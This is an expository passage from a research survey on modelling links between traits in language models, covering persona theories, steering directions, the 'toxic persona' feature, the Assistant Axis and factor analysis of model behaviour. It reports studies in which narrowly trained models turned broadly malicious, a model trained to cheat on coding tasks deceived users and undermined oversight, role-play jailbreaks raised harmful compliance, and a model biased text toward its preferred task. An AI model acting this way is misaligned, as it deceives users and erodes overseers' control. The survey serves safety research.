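Φ⁻¹, the probit, turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The slope β describes how strongly the trait spreads, and α shifts the line up or down. With the invented values α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice 31 per cent of the time, and one at 84 per cent on medicine would reach 62 per cent on repairs.

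For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and from different developers fell close to one line. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it explained a median of 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe advice and 94 per cent in sycophancy. In one exception, OLMo-3 had a slope of 0.16 for a pair of subjects where the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66.

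This supports the idea that unsafe advice is one disposition rather than a separate habit for each subject, but it doesn't test a link between two different traits. The persona account would predict a single disposition, since a character who is reckless about medicine is probably reckless about wiring.

Part of the study also fits the account poorly. A model processes text through a series of layers, and the researchers could restrict training to three of them. When they trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the earliest layers and 0.37 for the last. The training examples were the same in both cases, so they implied the same character. The persona rule is based only on the examples, so it doesn't explain why the spread would depend on which layers were trained.

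Zhou and colleagues are less encouraging about carrying results from one model to another, concluding that persona effects are predictable but not portable. Post-training strengthened some persona effects more than others, and in two of the seven pairs of models this uneven pattern reliably helped predict answers to new questions. But when the researchers used the pattern from a different model, it predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29. Rewording the prompts also made the pattern less useful for prediction.

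Zhou and colleagues did not test links between trained traits either. They changed a persona by describing it in the prompt, so mimicry could explain their result. Still, the result suggests that anyone building a network may need to re-estimate a link for each new model or wording.

Developers often fine-tune a model under a particular system prompt, and the behaviour it learns there sometimes appears everywhere. For example, OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona and found that they spread to other personas, so that its chatbot mentioned goblins in unsuitable conversations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this happens because a shared default persona influences every other persona the model adopts. If so, training under a prompt that brings out something close to the default should change the model everywhere, and the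 effects of training under a more distant prompt should stay local.

They fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours, fifteen system prompts and two starting models. Before training, they measured how far the model's activations under each prompt were from those under the default. The greater the distance, the more the behaviour stayed confined to the prompt it was trained under, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did by default. Sycophancy that it later learned under the playful prompt spread much more widely, which suggests that the distance has a causal effect on the spread.

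A researcher who wants to test a link between two traits by training one of them should therefore state the prompt used in training. If the other trait doesn't change, the traits may not be linked, or the training may have changed only a local persona.

### Links between different traits

Hunter and colleagues came closest to testing a whole network. They raised each of 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, spitefulness and cooperation, separately in three models and measured how much the other 23 changed. They raised the traits in four ways: by instruction, by examples in the prompt, by fine-tuning on 50 examples, and by reinforcement learning with another model's rating of the trait as the reward. The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the trait being raised.

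To see how well human theory predicted the effects of fine-tuning, they matched each trait to its nearest equivalent in personality research and had Claude Opus 5.5 supply the known correlations between those equivalents. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the observed changes, compared with 0.71 for predictions from the other models' fine-tuning results. Human theory therefore predicts some of the effects, but models share a good deal of structure that it misses.

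Some of the predictions were far off. Training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable and less caring towards users, and raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on the researchers' scale. This is the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. Training a model to claim that it is sentient often made it seek power.

A persona theorist can find characters to fit these results. A pushover goes along with anyone, including people who mean harm, and machines that become conscious in films tend to want control. But virtue ethics training also raised spitefulness, by 0.56, which is harder to explain with a character. The critic of the insecure-code result objected to this kind of after-the-fact explanation. The most direct test of the persona account would compare correlations among a base model's characters with human correlations as predictors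 of the same changes. Hunter and colleagues did not include the base-model correlations in their list of predictors, so this test still needs doing.

Their data allow a weaker test. The correlation between two traits among characters is the same whichever trait comes first. If persona selection were the whole explanation, raising spitefulness should change power-seeking about as much as raising power-seeking changes spitefulness, at least for small changes on a common scale. Under fine-tuning, the effect in one direction barely predicted the effect in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Under reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.56, which fits persona selection better.

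The training method also mattered more than the account would suggest. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning aimed at the same trait produced changes elsewhere that correlated at only 0.42, and Hunter and colleagues conclude that this challenges the strong form of the persona selection model. A defender could reasonably answer that the two methods train on different outputs, which may imply different characters. Fine-tuning uses examples written in advance, while reinforcement learning strengthens replies the model itself produced. But if so, naming the trait isn't enough to predict a link, and the researcher also has to specify the examples.

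Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance. They also found that models changed in characteristic ways whatever trait the training targeted, and they call this drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the model back towards its base version. If drift raises two traits together, they will look linked in every experiment even if they are unrelated. Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting each trait's average change across all the training runs.

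### What would count against the account

Marks and colleagues discuss several behaviours that no human character would show. For example, models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned privately that it does, told the user that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. The researchers regard these behaviours as failed simulations. A model may be simulating a knowledgeable Assistant but lack the ability to do it accurately, just as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who gets it wrong, without meaning the chemist to be ignorant. In the arithmetic case, they suspect that the model has learned that the Assistant answers "no" to simple questions like this, and has difficulty reconciling that with a knowledgeable character.

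A persona account has to allow for failed simulation, just as any account of a character has to allow for the author's limits. But if researchers can attribute every strange behaviour to failed simulation, no behaviour can count against the account. Marks and colleagues offer one limit. They agree that it would be evidence against their account if a model behaved like an author who gives a character odd lines for some purpose outside the story, such as sending a coded message.

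If an error is a failed simulation, caused by a missing ability, it should become rarer as models improve and should appear whichever character the model writes. An odd habit that grows more common in stronger models, or that reliably earns reward, would need another explanation. Failed simulation already explains the arithmetic example poorly, because the model's own reasoning contained the right answer.

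A nomological network should treat errors of ability and traits of character as separate constructs. McCoy and colleagues' experiments suggest that language models are sensitive to answer probability, which is a good example of an error of ability. The training account explains why miscounting and misreading ciphers should go together, but the persona account does not.

Evidence about the source of the training examples is more troublesome for persona accounts. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked whether ordinary human writing could cause emergent misalignment. They found that relevant subject matter was not enough, and that the structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of model-written text, played an important part. On a persona account, bad advice from a human should imply a bad character as clearly as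 bad advice from a model. One possible reply is that text which doesn't sound like the Assistant is weak evidence about the Assistant's character. That would be compatible with the results from the bee and crow stories, which a language model wrote.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how well the account will hold up as developers do more post-training. Longer post-training could give a model more opportunity to learn goals that belong to no character, but they find it plausible that the account will stay as useful as it has been. A participant in the discussion of their essay predicted that reinforcement learning would distort the Assistant until its values no longer resembled its original ones. If either happens, links estimated from a base model should become less accurate for the trained model as reinforcement learning continues. Researchers with access to versions saved during training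 could measure this directly.

### What lies behind the Assistant

Even if the Assistant has a character's traits, something else in the model might also pursue goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this, three of which lead to different networks.

| View | What pursues goals | What the network should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the personas; the model runs them as a neutral simulator | The Assistant's traits go together as they do among characters, and change together when a prompt brings out another character |
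| Router | The personas, plus a simple learned mechanism that switches between them | Traits go together within a stretch of conversation, and whatever triggers a switch changes many traits at once |
| Shoggoth (named after a fictional monster) | The model itself, which plays the Assistant for its own ends | Some tendencies stay the same whichever character is speaking, and links found in ordinary conversations can fail in rare, high-stakes ones |

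Marks and colleagues give an example that distinguishes the first two views. If developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to portray an Assistant who knows about the event and lies, or it might learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Both would give the same denial, but the lying Assistant should also lie about other things, while the replacement should be honest and ignorant of everything else that happened after 2020. A researcher could test this by asking about the 2022 World Cup in the same conversation.

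They also ran their own experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide the model's task. On heads it would work out the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice, and on tails it would write code to help someone poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the user reported the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, the model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The base model gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

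The model was writing the user's words here, not the Assistant's. On a strict operating-system view, the split should be even, because a user reporting a coin toss has no reason to favour either side. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. Defenders of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits leak into the model's other writing. The model may also have learned to write stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Marks and colleagues don't think the result decides between these explanations.

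Leakage could explain almost any result unless we specify how far it extends. Zhao and colleagues' work suggests a way to do that. They trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted all of them. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26 per cent, so the default persona's tendency partly survived a contrary instruction. The original model accepted none with or without that prompt. If leakage from the default persona explains the coin result, the bias should shrink as the prompt moves the model further from that persona, and it might even reverse under a prompt for a character who would enjoy the harmful task. If the preference belongs to the model itself, the bias should stay about the same under every prompt.

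## Predicting relations from a model's internal representations

Researchers can also look for links between traits in what a model computes as it writes. If two traits depend on the same internal pattern, changing that pattern should change both. This work requires access to the model's weights, so most of it uses open models or comes from the companies that build closed ones.

### Finding a trait direction

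A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and adds its results to them. In Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model, the list has 3,584 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A trait direction is a direction in that space along which the trait gets stronger.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the search for such directions, using traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (stating made-up facts). Their method needs only a plain description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, apply it to the Big Five in these steps:

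1. A strong language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its absence. It also writes 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide.
2. The model under study answers half the questions under both kinds of prompt. Another model scores each answer for the trait, from 0 to 100.
3. The researchers record the activations at one layer while the model writes, and average them over each group of answers.
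4. They subtract the average for answers that lack the trait from the average for answers that show it.
5. They add the result to the model's activations while it answers the remaining questions, and check whether the trait scores change.

In symbols, the direction v and the steered activations are

v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

h → h + αv

where h is the list of activations and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the trait. When Feng and colleagues added the direction for "outgoing", the trait score rose from 45 to 85 at α = 1 and to 98 at α = 2. Subtracting it lowered the score to 23. Some traits barely moved. The score for "self-interested" rose only from 8 to 21 at α = 2, probably because safety training works against it, and "dependable" started at 94, which left no room to rise.

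The fifth step is important because the two groups of answers may differ in other ways. If the anxious answers are also longer, the subtraction yields a direction that partly represents length. Steering shows whether the direction changes the behaviour.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also found that post-training can push a model along these directions, sometimes in ways the developers did not expect. If training for one trait moves the activations along the direction for another, researchers can predict, before testing, that behaviour related to the second trait will change too.

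### From two directions to a link

The simplest way to compare two directions is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in a and b, and |a| is the length of a. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. A positive cosine predicts a positive link.

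Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and a researcher found these averages:

| Answers | Average activations |
|---|---|
| Flattering | (5, 6, 2) |
| Frank | (2, 2, 2) |
| Confident | (2, 6, 5) |
| Hedged | (2, 2, 2) |

The flattery direction is (3, 4, 0) and the confidence direction is (0, 4, 3). Both have length 5 and their dot product is 16, so their cosine is 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64. Adding the flattery direction once therefore moves the activations 64 per cent of the way from hedged to confident. If hedged answers score 20 for confidence, confident ones score 80, and the score rises in a straight line between them, steering the model towards flattery should raise its confidence score from 20 to about 58.

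The researcher then steers flattery and measures confidence. A confidence score near 58 would support the link. A score still near 20 would mean that the overlap does not affect how confident the model sounds. The overlap lies entirely in the second number, which might reflect something incidental, such as a cheerful tone in both sets of answers. The cosine is therefore only a prediction, which the researcher tests by steering one trait and measuring the other.

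The size of the effect also depends on the lengths of the directions. If the flattery direction were twice as long, adding it once would move the model 128 per cent of the way to confident, while adding the confidence direction once would move it only 32 per cent of the way to flattering. The sign of the effect should be the same both ways, so researchers can check a link by steering each trait in turn.

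It is hard to say how large the cosine between two trait directions must be to suggest that the traits are related. The typical cosine between traits that no theory connects would be a fairer baseline than the cosine between random directions. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would nearly always have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, so 0.1 is large by that standard. But most trait directions compare a model playing one part with the same model playing another, so they may share features that have nothing to do with either trait.

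### Whether trait directions are independent

Researchers disagree about how much the Big Five directions overlap. Feng and colleagues describe theirs as approximately perpendicular, which would predict few links between traits. But their directions for "nervous" and "careless" had a positive cosine similarity, which they attribute to text in which anxious people are also distracted or clumsy. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports clearer overlaps, such as the one between agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the directions to be perpendicular made steering much weaker, which suggests that the overlaps are part of how the model represents these traits.

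Some of the disagreement may come from the method used to find each trait's direction. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) compares regression, which finds the direction that best predicts a trait score, with a method that finds the direction along which activations vary most. The regression directions overlapped little between traits, and they were almost perpendicular to the directions the other method found for the same traits. A researcher who saw the cosines before choosing a method could pick the network they preferred, so researchers should choose the method first.

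Steering can also show that several supposed traits are one trait. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes directions for autonomy, tool use, persistence, deference and attitude to risk. All five, including the deference direction, mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The persistence and risk directions each changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but changed their target traits by only 0.52 and 0.40 respectively. The directions still differed in the kind of action they encouraged. The autonomy direction raised code execution from 0 to 48 per cent of the model's tool calls, while with the tool-use direction 88 per cent of calls were web searches.

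These five measures do not show discriminant validity by Campbell and Fiske's standard. A network for this model would work better with one construct, a general readiness to act, linked separately to each kind of action.

### Comparing trait directions with human trait structure

Borrowing human theory would look more reasonable if a model's trait directions closely matched the human pattern. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) made the largest such comparison in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. Their human data were about 77 million ratings from an online quiz in which volunteers placed fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two scales are closely related if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

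The researchers then found a direction in Qwen 2.5-7B for each of 385 scales and correlated every pair of directions. The resulting table of 73,920 trait pairs correlated at 0.77 with the matching human table, and at 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs that people treat as near-synonyms. Two broad dimensions, intellectual competence and social warmth, accounted for 59 per cent of the variation among the model's directions. Psychologists had already found the same two dimensions in human judgments of personality.

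Part of the agreement may come from the prompts. The researchers told the model to be a character whom volunteers had rated as extreme on a trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". If the same characters are extreme on two scales, the model will write similar answers for both, which will make the two directions similar. Prompts that named only the trait lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64 on the 220 traits where the researchers could compare the two kinds of prompt. The agreement is still substantial, but the variation the two tables share falls from about 60 to 40 per cent.

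The human table also describes impressions of characters, not how traits go together in real people. Persona accounts predict a close match, since on these accounts a model's traits should follow the pattern among the characters it has learned. But Geng and colleagues did not test whether the model's behavior depends on this structure, and they studied only one model.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, tested behaviour in 13 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered each Big Five trait up and down and scored all five traits in the model's replies to everyday scenarios. They compared the results with the "Big Two" theory of human personality, in which conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism go together, as do extraversion and openness.

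| Predicted link | Models that showed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness (positive) | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness (negative) | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness (positive) | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness (negative) | 1 |

No model showed all four links. A link counted only if it had the right sign whichever trait the researchers steered and in whichever direction. That standard is demanding, but the models failed it in more than half the cases, which still makes the Big Two a poor guide to them. The last row is the most useful result because human theory makes a definite prediction there and nearly every model failed to match it.

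The two studies are compatible. Geng and colleagues compared the model's directions with people's impressions of characters, while Blas and colleagues compared the effects of steering with correlations among real people. A model could represent traits much as readers do and still not change its behaviour the way a person would.

### The toxic persona feature

The methods described so far start from a trait that a researcher has named. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead used the model's activations to find candidate traits. They studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training on bad advice or insecure code.

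They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the original model with each one, and identified the ten that affected misalignment most.

The most effective feature was active in text that quotes morally dubious characters, and in prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a new persona. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions suppressed them. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

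The feature gives several links that a researcher could put in a network:

- Steering it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it state more falsehoods. A different feature, connected with sarcasm, did increase falsehoods. Someone who thought of misalignment as general badness would have expected the two to rise together.
- Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction than models trained on subtly wrong advice. They also gave more satirical or absurd answers.
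- A model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored zero on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. It also deceived users and undermined oversight more often.

The third result is the most impressive because the feature picked up a change that the behavioural test missed. It is also the closest to a real prediction, though the researchers did not present it as one made in advance. The feature's activity rose when 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while misalignment appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code, so the feature could also give an early warning.

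The account is incomplete, however, because no badly trained model misbehaved in a pattern that matched the effect of any single feature. Several features must combine in ways the researchers could not yet describe. Vetter and colleagues found similar results in four open models, where steering single features produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62 per cent. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

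### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the main way a model's personas differ. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected up to 1,200 answers for each role. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the dimensions along which these averages varied most.

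The main dimension was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, consultants and analysts were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over the other roles.

They also calculated the cosine between this axis and directions for 240 traits. In Qwen, "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" pointed towards the Assistant, and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" pointed away from it. This suggests that whatever moves a model away from the Assistant should weaken the first group of traits and strengthen the second.

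Lu and colleagues tested the idea on harmful answers rather than on each trait. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant end, while talk about users' emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved them away. In a separate test on Qwen, they gave the model a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The further the first answer lay from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Limiting how far the activations could drift along the axis cut harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

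"Angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave many more harmful answers, so distance from the Assistant is not the same as malice. A network should therefore treat this distance as a separate construct that makes harmful behaviour possible, and use the particular character to predict whether it happens. The axis would also provide a scale for the coin-flip experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, because it measures how far a prompt has moved the model from its default.

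The links vary between models. Lu and colleagues added the axis to two base models and prompted them to describe themselves. Both mentioned agreeable traits, such as kindness, more often. Gemma also described itself as less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama described itself as less open. The link with agreeableness is a good candidate for one shared across models, and the other links may hold only in particular models.

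### An audit of 53 traits

Steering can reveal a link between traits only if it can shift the trait being steered. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested which of 53 traits steering could shift in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered the behaviour of therapists, primary-school teachers and software agents, as well as general style. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. Intractable traits started low and stayed low, or yielded no usable steering direction.

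All nine agent traits, such as being goal-oriented, were natural in both models, as were six of the seven therapist traits that a psychologist rated as desirable. Each of the ten therapist traits the psychologist rated as undesirable was steerable in at least one model, and none was natural in both. The largest gains came from exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. Of the 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen and 7 in gpt-oss.

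If a model already has the highest possible score for conscientiousness, steering it towards agreeableness can't raise that score, so the researcher will see no link between the two traits in the network, even though one may exist. Steering downwards would help with natural traits, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically.

Failing to find a direction for a trait is also only weak evidence that a model lacks the trait. The researchers could not find a direction for "evil" in gpt-oss because the model refused to write the examples. When they took one from a version that someone else had trained to be amoral and added it to the original model, the original model's evil score reached 62.

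Zeng and colleagues also steered all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen, adding both traits' directions at full strength. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both became much weaker in 40. The average cosine was 0.13 for the pairs in which both stayed strong and 0.24 for those in which both weakened. One would expect the opposite, because similar directions should help two traits appear together. Part of the reason may be that similar directions add up to a longer combined vector. But for two directions of equal length, the combined vector is only about 5 per cent longer at a cosine of 0.24 than at 0.13, which is probably too little to explain the whole difference. Zeng and colleagues conclude that cosine is useful but insufficient, and their data support that.

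### Directions that represent the concept

A direction found from descriptions of a trait may reflect what the model has learned about the concept rather than its own tendency to show the trait. Similarly, comparing a model's answers when it is asked to act anxious with its calm answers yields a direction for portraying anxiety, which the model may never use when it hesitates over a user's request.

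Blas and colleagues found some directions that separated high from low trait levels perfectly in every test but were poor at changing behaviour. They obtained these directions by having the model answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a statement described it, and they attribute the perfect separation to the words "Yes" and "No". Directions found from the statements themselves almost never separated the two groups perfectly, yet gave the strongest steering in about 90 per cent of comparisons on open-ended scenarios.

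Geng and colleagues found a related problem when they used their directions to read personality from characters' quoted lines. Across all 385 traits, the typical correlation with human ratings was 0.33. The method went wrong for characters who talk differently from how they behave. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined, while people rate him as a spontaneous goof-off. A language model's output is also talk, so directions like these could measure its manner of speaking rather than its disposition.

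Researchers can check whether a direction in a model's activations represents only the concept of a trait by testing it on tasks that don't ask for the trait. If the sycophancy direction becomes more active just before a model abandons a correct answer in a programming task, and subtracting it makes the model keep that answer, then the direction reflects more than the concept. If it becomes active only for stories about flatterers, it belongs in the network as knowledge about sycophancy.

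### Looking where the light is

Interpretability research is biased toward patterns that are easy to find, which may not be the ones that matter most. The easiest may be those that the model learned from ordinary text and reused after post-training, because researchers can describe them in words and recognise them in documents.

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on GPT-4o's pretraining data because they suspected that the important representations form at that stage. An autoencoder trained this way is better suited to finding villains and sarcasm than to finding a habit that post-training created and no author described. Because the method favoured features like the toxic persona, that feature's success supports persona accounts less than it first seems to.

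The network may miss the links that only training predicts. A model that refuses often and hedges little has no obvious counterpart in fiction, so a search through familiar characters would probably miss it. Wang and colleagues accept that their case was easy, because the extra training was brief and the bad behaviour was already known. For longer training they suggest other tools, such as crosscoders, which build one dictionary of features for two versions of a model and can show which features exist in only one of them. Researchers would still have to test the features that have no obvious name.

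### Damage from steering

Steering pushes a model into states it may never reach on its own, and steering strongly enough in any direction will damage it. If the damage makes the model sound careless, every trait will appear to cause carelessness.

Lu and colleagues saw something like this when they steered Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant and the models began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, steering gpt-oss towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points on average.

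Most researchers limit the damage by stopping when the text breaks down. Blas and colleagues stopped once a classifier's average fluency score fell below 95 per cent of normal, and Wang and colleagues allowed at most 10 per cent incoherent answers. But fluent text can still contain errors. An essay about *Finding Nemo* that Blas and colleagues print as an example of fluent steering changes the father's name from Marlin to Martin partway through.

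A better check is to steer both ways. If L is the real effect of trait A on trait B and D is the effect of damage, then

change when adding A = L + D

change when subtracting A = −L + D

L is half the difference between the two changes. Suppose confidence rises by 20 points when a researcher adds flattery and by 12 when she subtracts it. The link then accounts for only 4 of the 20 points, and damage accounts for the other 16. This calculation assumes that the damage is equal in both directions, which researchers can test with random directions of the same length. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this control.

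### Whether a trait must exist and cause the score

These findings bear on a dispute about what makes a test valid. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores, so a network of correlations is not enough. This requirement matters even more for language models, because a model that copies the human pattern could satisfy every correlation in a borrowed network without having the trait.

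Freiesleben answers that this asks too much. Reasoning in people is at least plausibly connected to biological mechanisms, but he argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, beyond behaving as a reasoner does. He considers whether interpretability could supply the missing mechanism and finds the evidence fragmentary, mostly concerning narrow things such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition rather than abilities such as reasoning.

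Defenders of the causal account could accept this and stop talking about models' capabilities. Freiesleben thinks that would be too restrictive, since such talk helps people predict and evaluate what models do. Defenders could instead define a capability as the behaviour itself. But doing well on one kind of task doesn't cause a model to do well on another, so this definition leaves only correlations, which the nomological account already offers.

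Borsboom argues that describing how a term relates to others in any network gives the term a meaning but does not show that it refers to anything. He adds that few psychological terms have relations precise enough to pick out one thing. Freiesleben responds that psychologists' networks are sparse because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can test a model on as many as they like.

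The steering studies weaken Freiesleben's claim about fragmentary evidence, but only for some constructs. The toxic persona feature is much broader than a landmark. It affects behaviour across many subjects and separates models that act maliciously after bad training from models that don't. Adding the feature produces this behaviour, and removing the feature suppresses it. For this tendency, that meets much of what Borsboom and his colleagues ask for. The Assistant Axis comes close too, since a model's position on it predicts harmful answers and limiting drift along it reduces them.

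The evidence for traits such as conscientiousness or anxiety is weaker. Strongly steering a model in one direction can change its score, but that does not show that ordinary differences in the same direction explain why one model scores higher than another. Zeng and colleagues also cite a mathematical result by Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) that successful steering cannot by itself identify the direction a model uses, because other directions could have the same effect. None of these studies looked for a mechanism behind reasoning, Freiesleben's main example, so his objection still holds for reasoning.

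Researchers could test the causal requirement more directly by comparing a model before and after extra training. Suppose the training raises the model's sycophancy score from 40 to 70. Researchers would measure the model's average activation along the sycophancy direction before and after training, then set the trained model's activation along that direction back to its earlier value. If the score fell to 45, the direction would account for 25 of the 30 points. If the score stayed near 70, the direction would not explain the increase, though it might still be a good way to make a model flatter people.

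## Finding relations in observed model behaviour

Researchers can also look for links without any theory of where they come from. They measure many behaviours in many models, find which behaviours rise and fall together, and treat each such group as a candidate construct. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five in roughly this way, by collecting the adjectives people use to describe one another and finding which ones went together. The method doesn't need access to a model's weights, so it can cover the closed commercial models that most steering studies leave out. It can also find traits that have no name yet.

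### How factor analysis works

The usual tool is factor analysis, which tries to account for a table of correlations with a few hidden quantities called factors. Suppose a researcher counts three habits in a large group of models and finds these invented correlations:

| Pair of habits | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Adding disclaimers, offering further help | .72 |
| Adding disclaimers, giving background nobody asked for | .63 |
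| Offering further help, giving background nobody asked for | .56 |

A single factor, which we could call wordiness, would explain all three correlations. Each habit has a loading, which here is its correlation with the factor. If nothing else connects two habits, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. The squared loading for disclaimers is therefore .72 × .63 ÷ .56 = .81, so the loading is .9. The loadings for offers and background are .8 and .7.

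Three habits aren't enough to test whether a single factor explains them, because some set of three loadings will nearly always reproduce their three correlations. A fourth habit adds three new correlations but only one new loading. If closing caveats load at .6, they should correlate at .54, .48 and .42 with the other habits. If they correlate at .54 with disclaimers and at zero with the rest, one factor isn't enough.

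With hundreds of habits, a computer finds the loadings that fit best, but the researcher still decides how many factors to keep and which rotation to use. Many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well, and a rotation is a rule for choosing one of them. The researcher usually aims for a set in which each habit loads heavily on one factor and little on the others. Some rotations force the factors to be uncorrelated and others allow them to correlate, so a finding that two factors are independent may only reflect the choice of rotation.

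### A questionnaire written for models

Most studies that found a gap between a model's self-description and its behaviour used human questionnaires, so the gap might have come from applying human traits to models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, removed that possibility by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Contreras drafted the items under 12 topics, each with 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five scenarios with four possible replies.

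He gave every item 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time, to 25 models from 17 developers. He used half of the runs to find factors among the 240 rating statements and the other half to check them. He kept 100 statements, which formed five factors:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests
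- boldness: giving original, opinionated answers
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help

All five factors replicated well. Tucker's congruence, the cosine between a factor's loadings in the two halves, was at least .957, and analysts usually treat factors with a congruence above .95 as the same. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as scores on a factor's statements correlate more strongly across models, was at least .930.

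But both halves came from the same 25 models, so this mainly shows that a model answers the same way when asked again. Contreras also repeated the analysis leaving out one developer at a time. At least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on their factor every time, but Verbosity changed a good deal without OpenAI's four models, with a congruence of .611.

Other checks gave worse results. Contreras had set a threshold of .90 in advance on a standard index of fit, where 1 is perfect, but a strict version of the five-factor model scored .528 and a looser one .646. The five factors accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in answers. A common rule, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in random data, gave 19. Contreras judged that most of the 19 reflected small quirks of method, and chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors.

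The scoring key also seems flawed, because every statement on a factor counts in the same direction. Agreeing with any of the ten boldness statements raises a model's boldness score, and disagreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness statements raises its responsiveness score. Those 29 include a statement that the model treats instructions as a starting point and another that it follows them exactly as given. The two are close to opposites, yet a model gets a higher responsiveness score by rejecting both than by rejecting only one.

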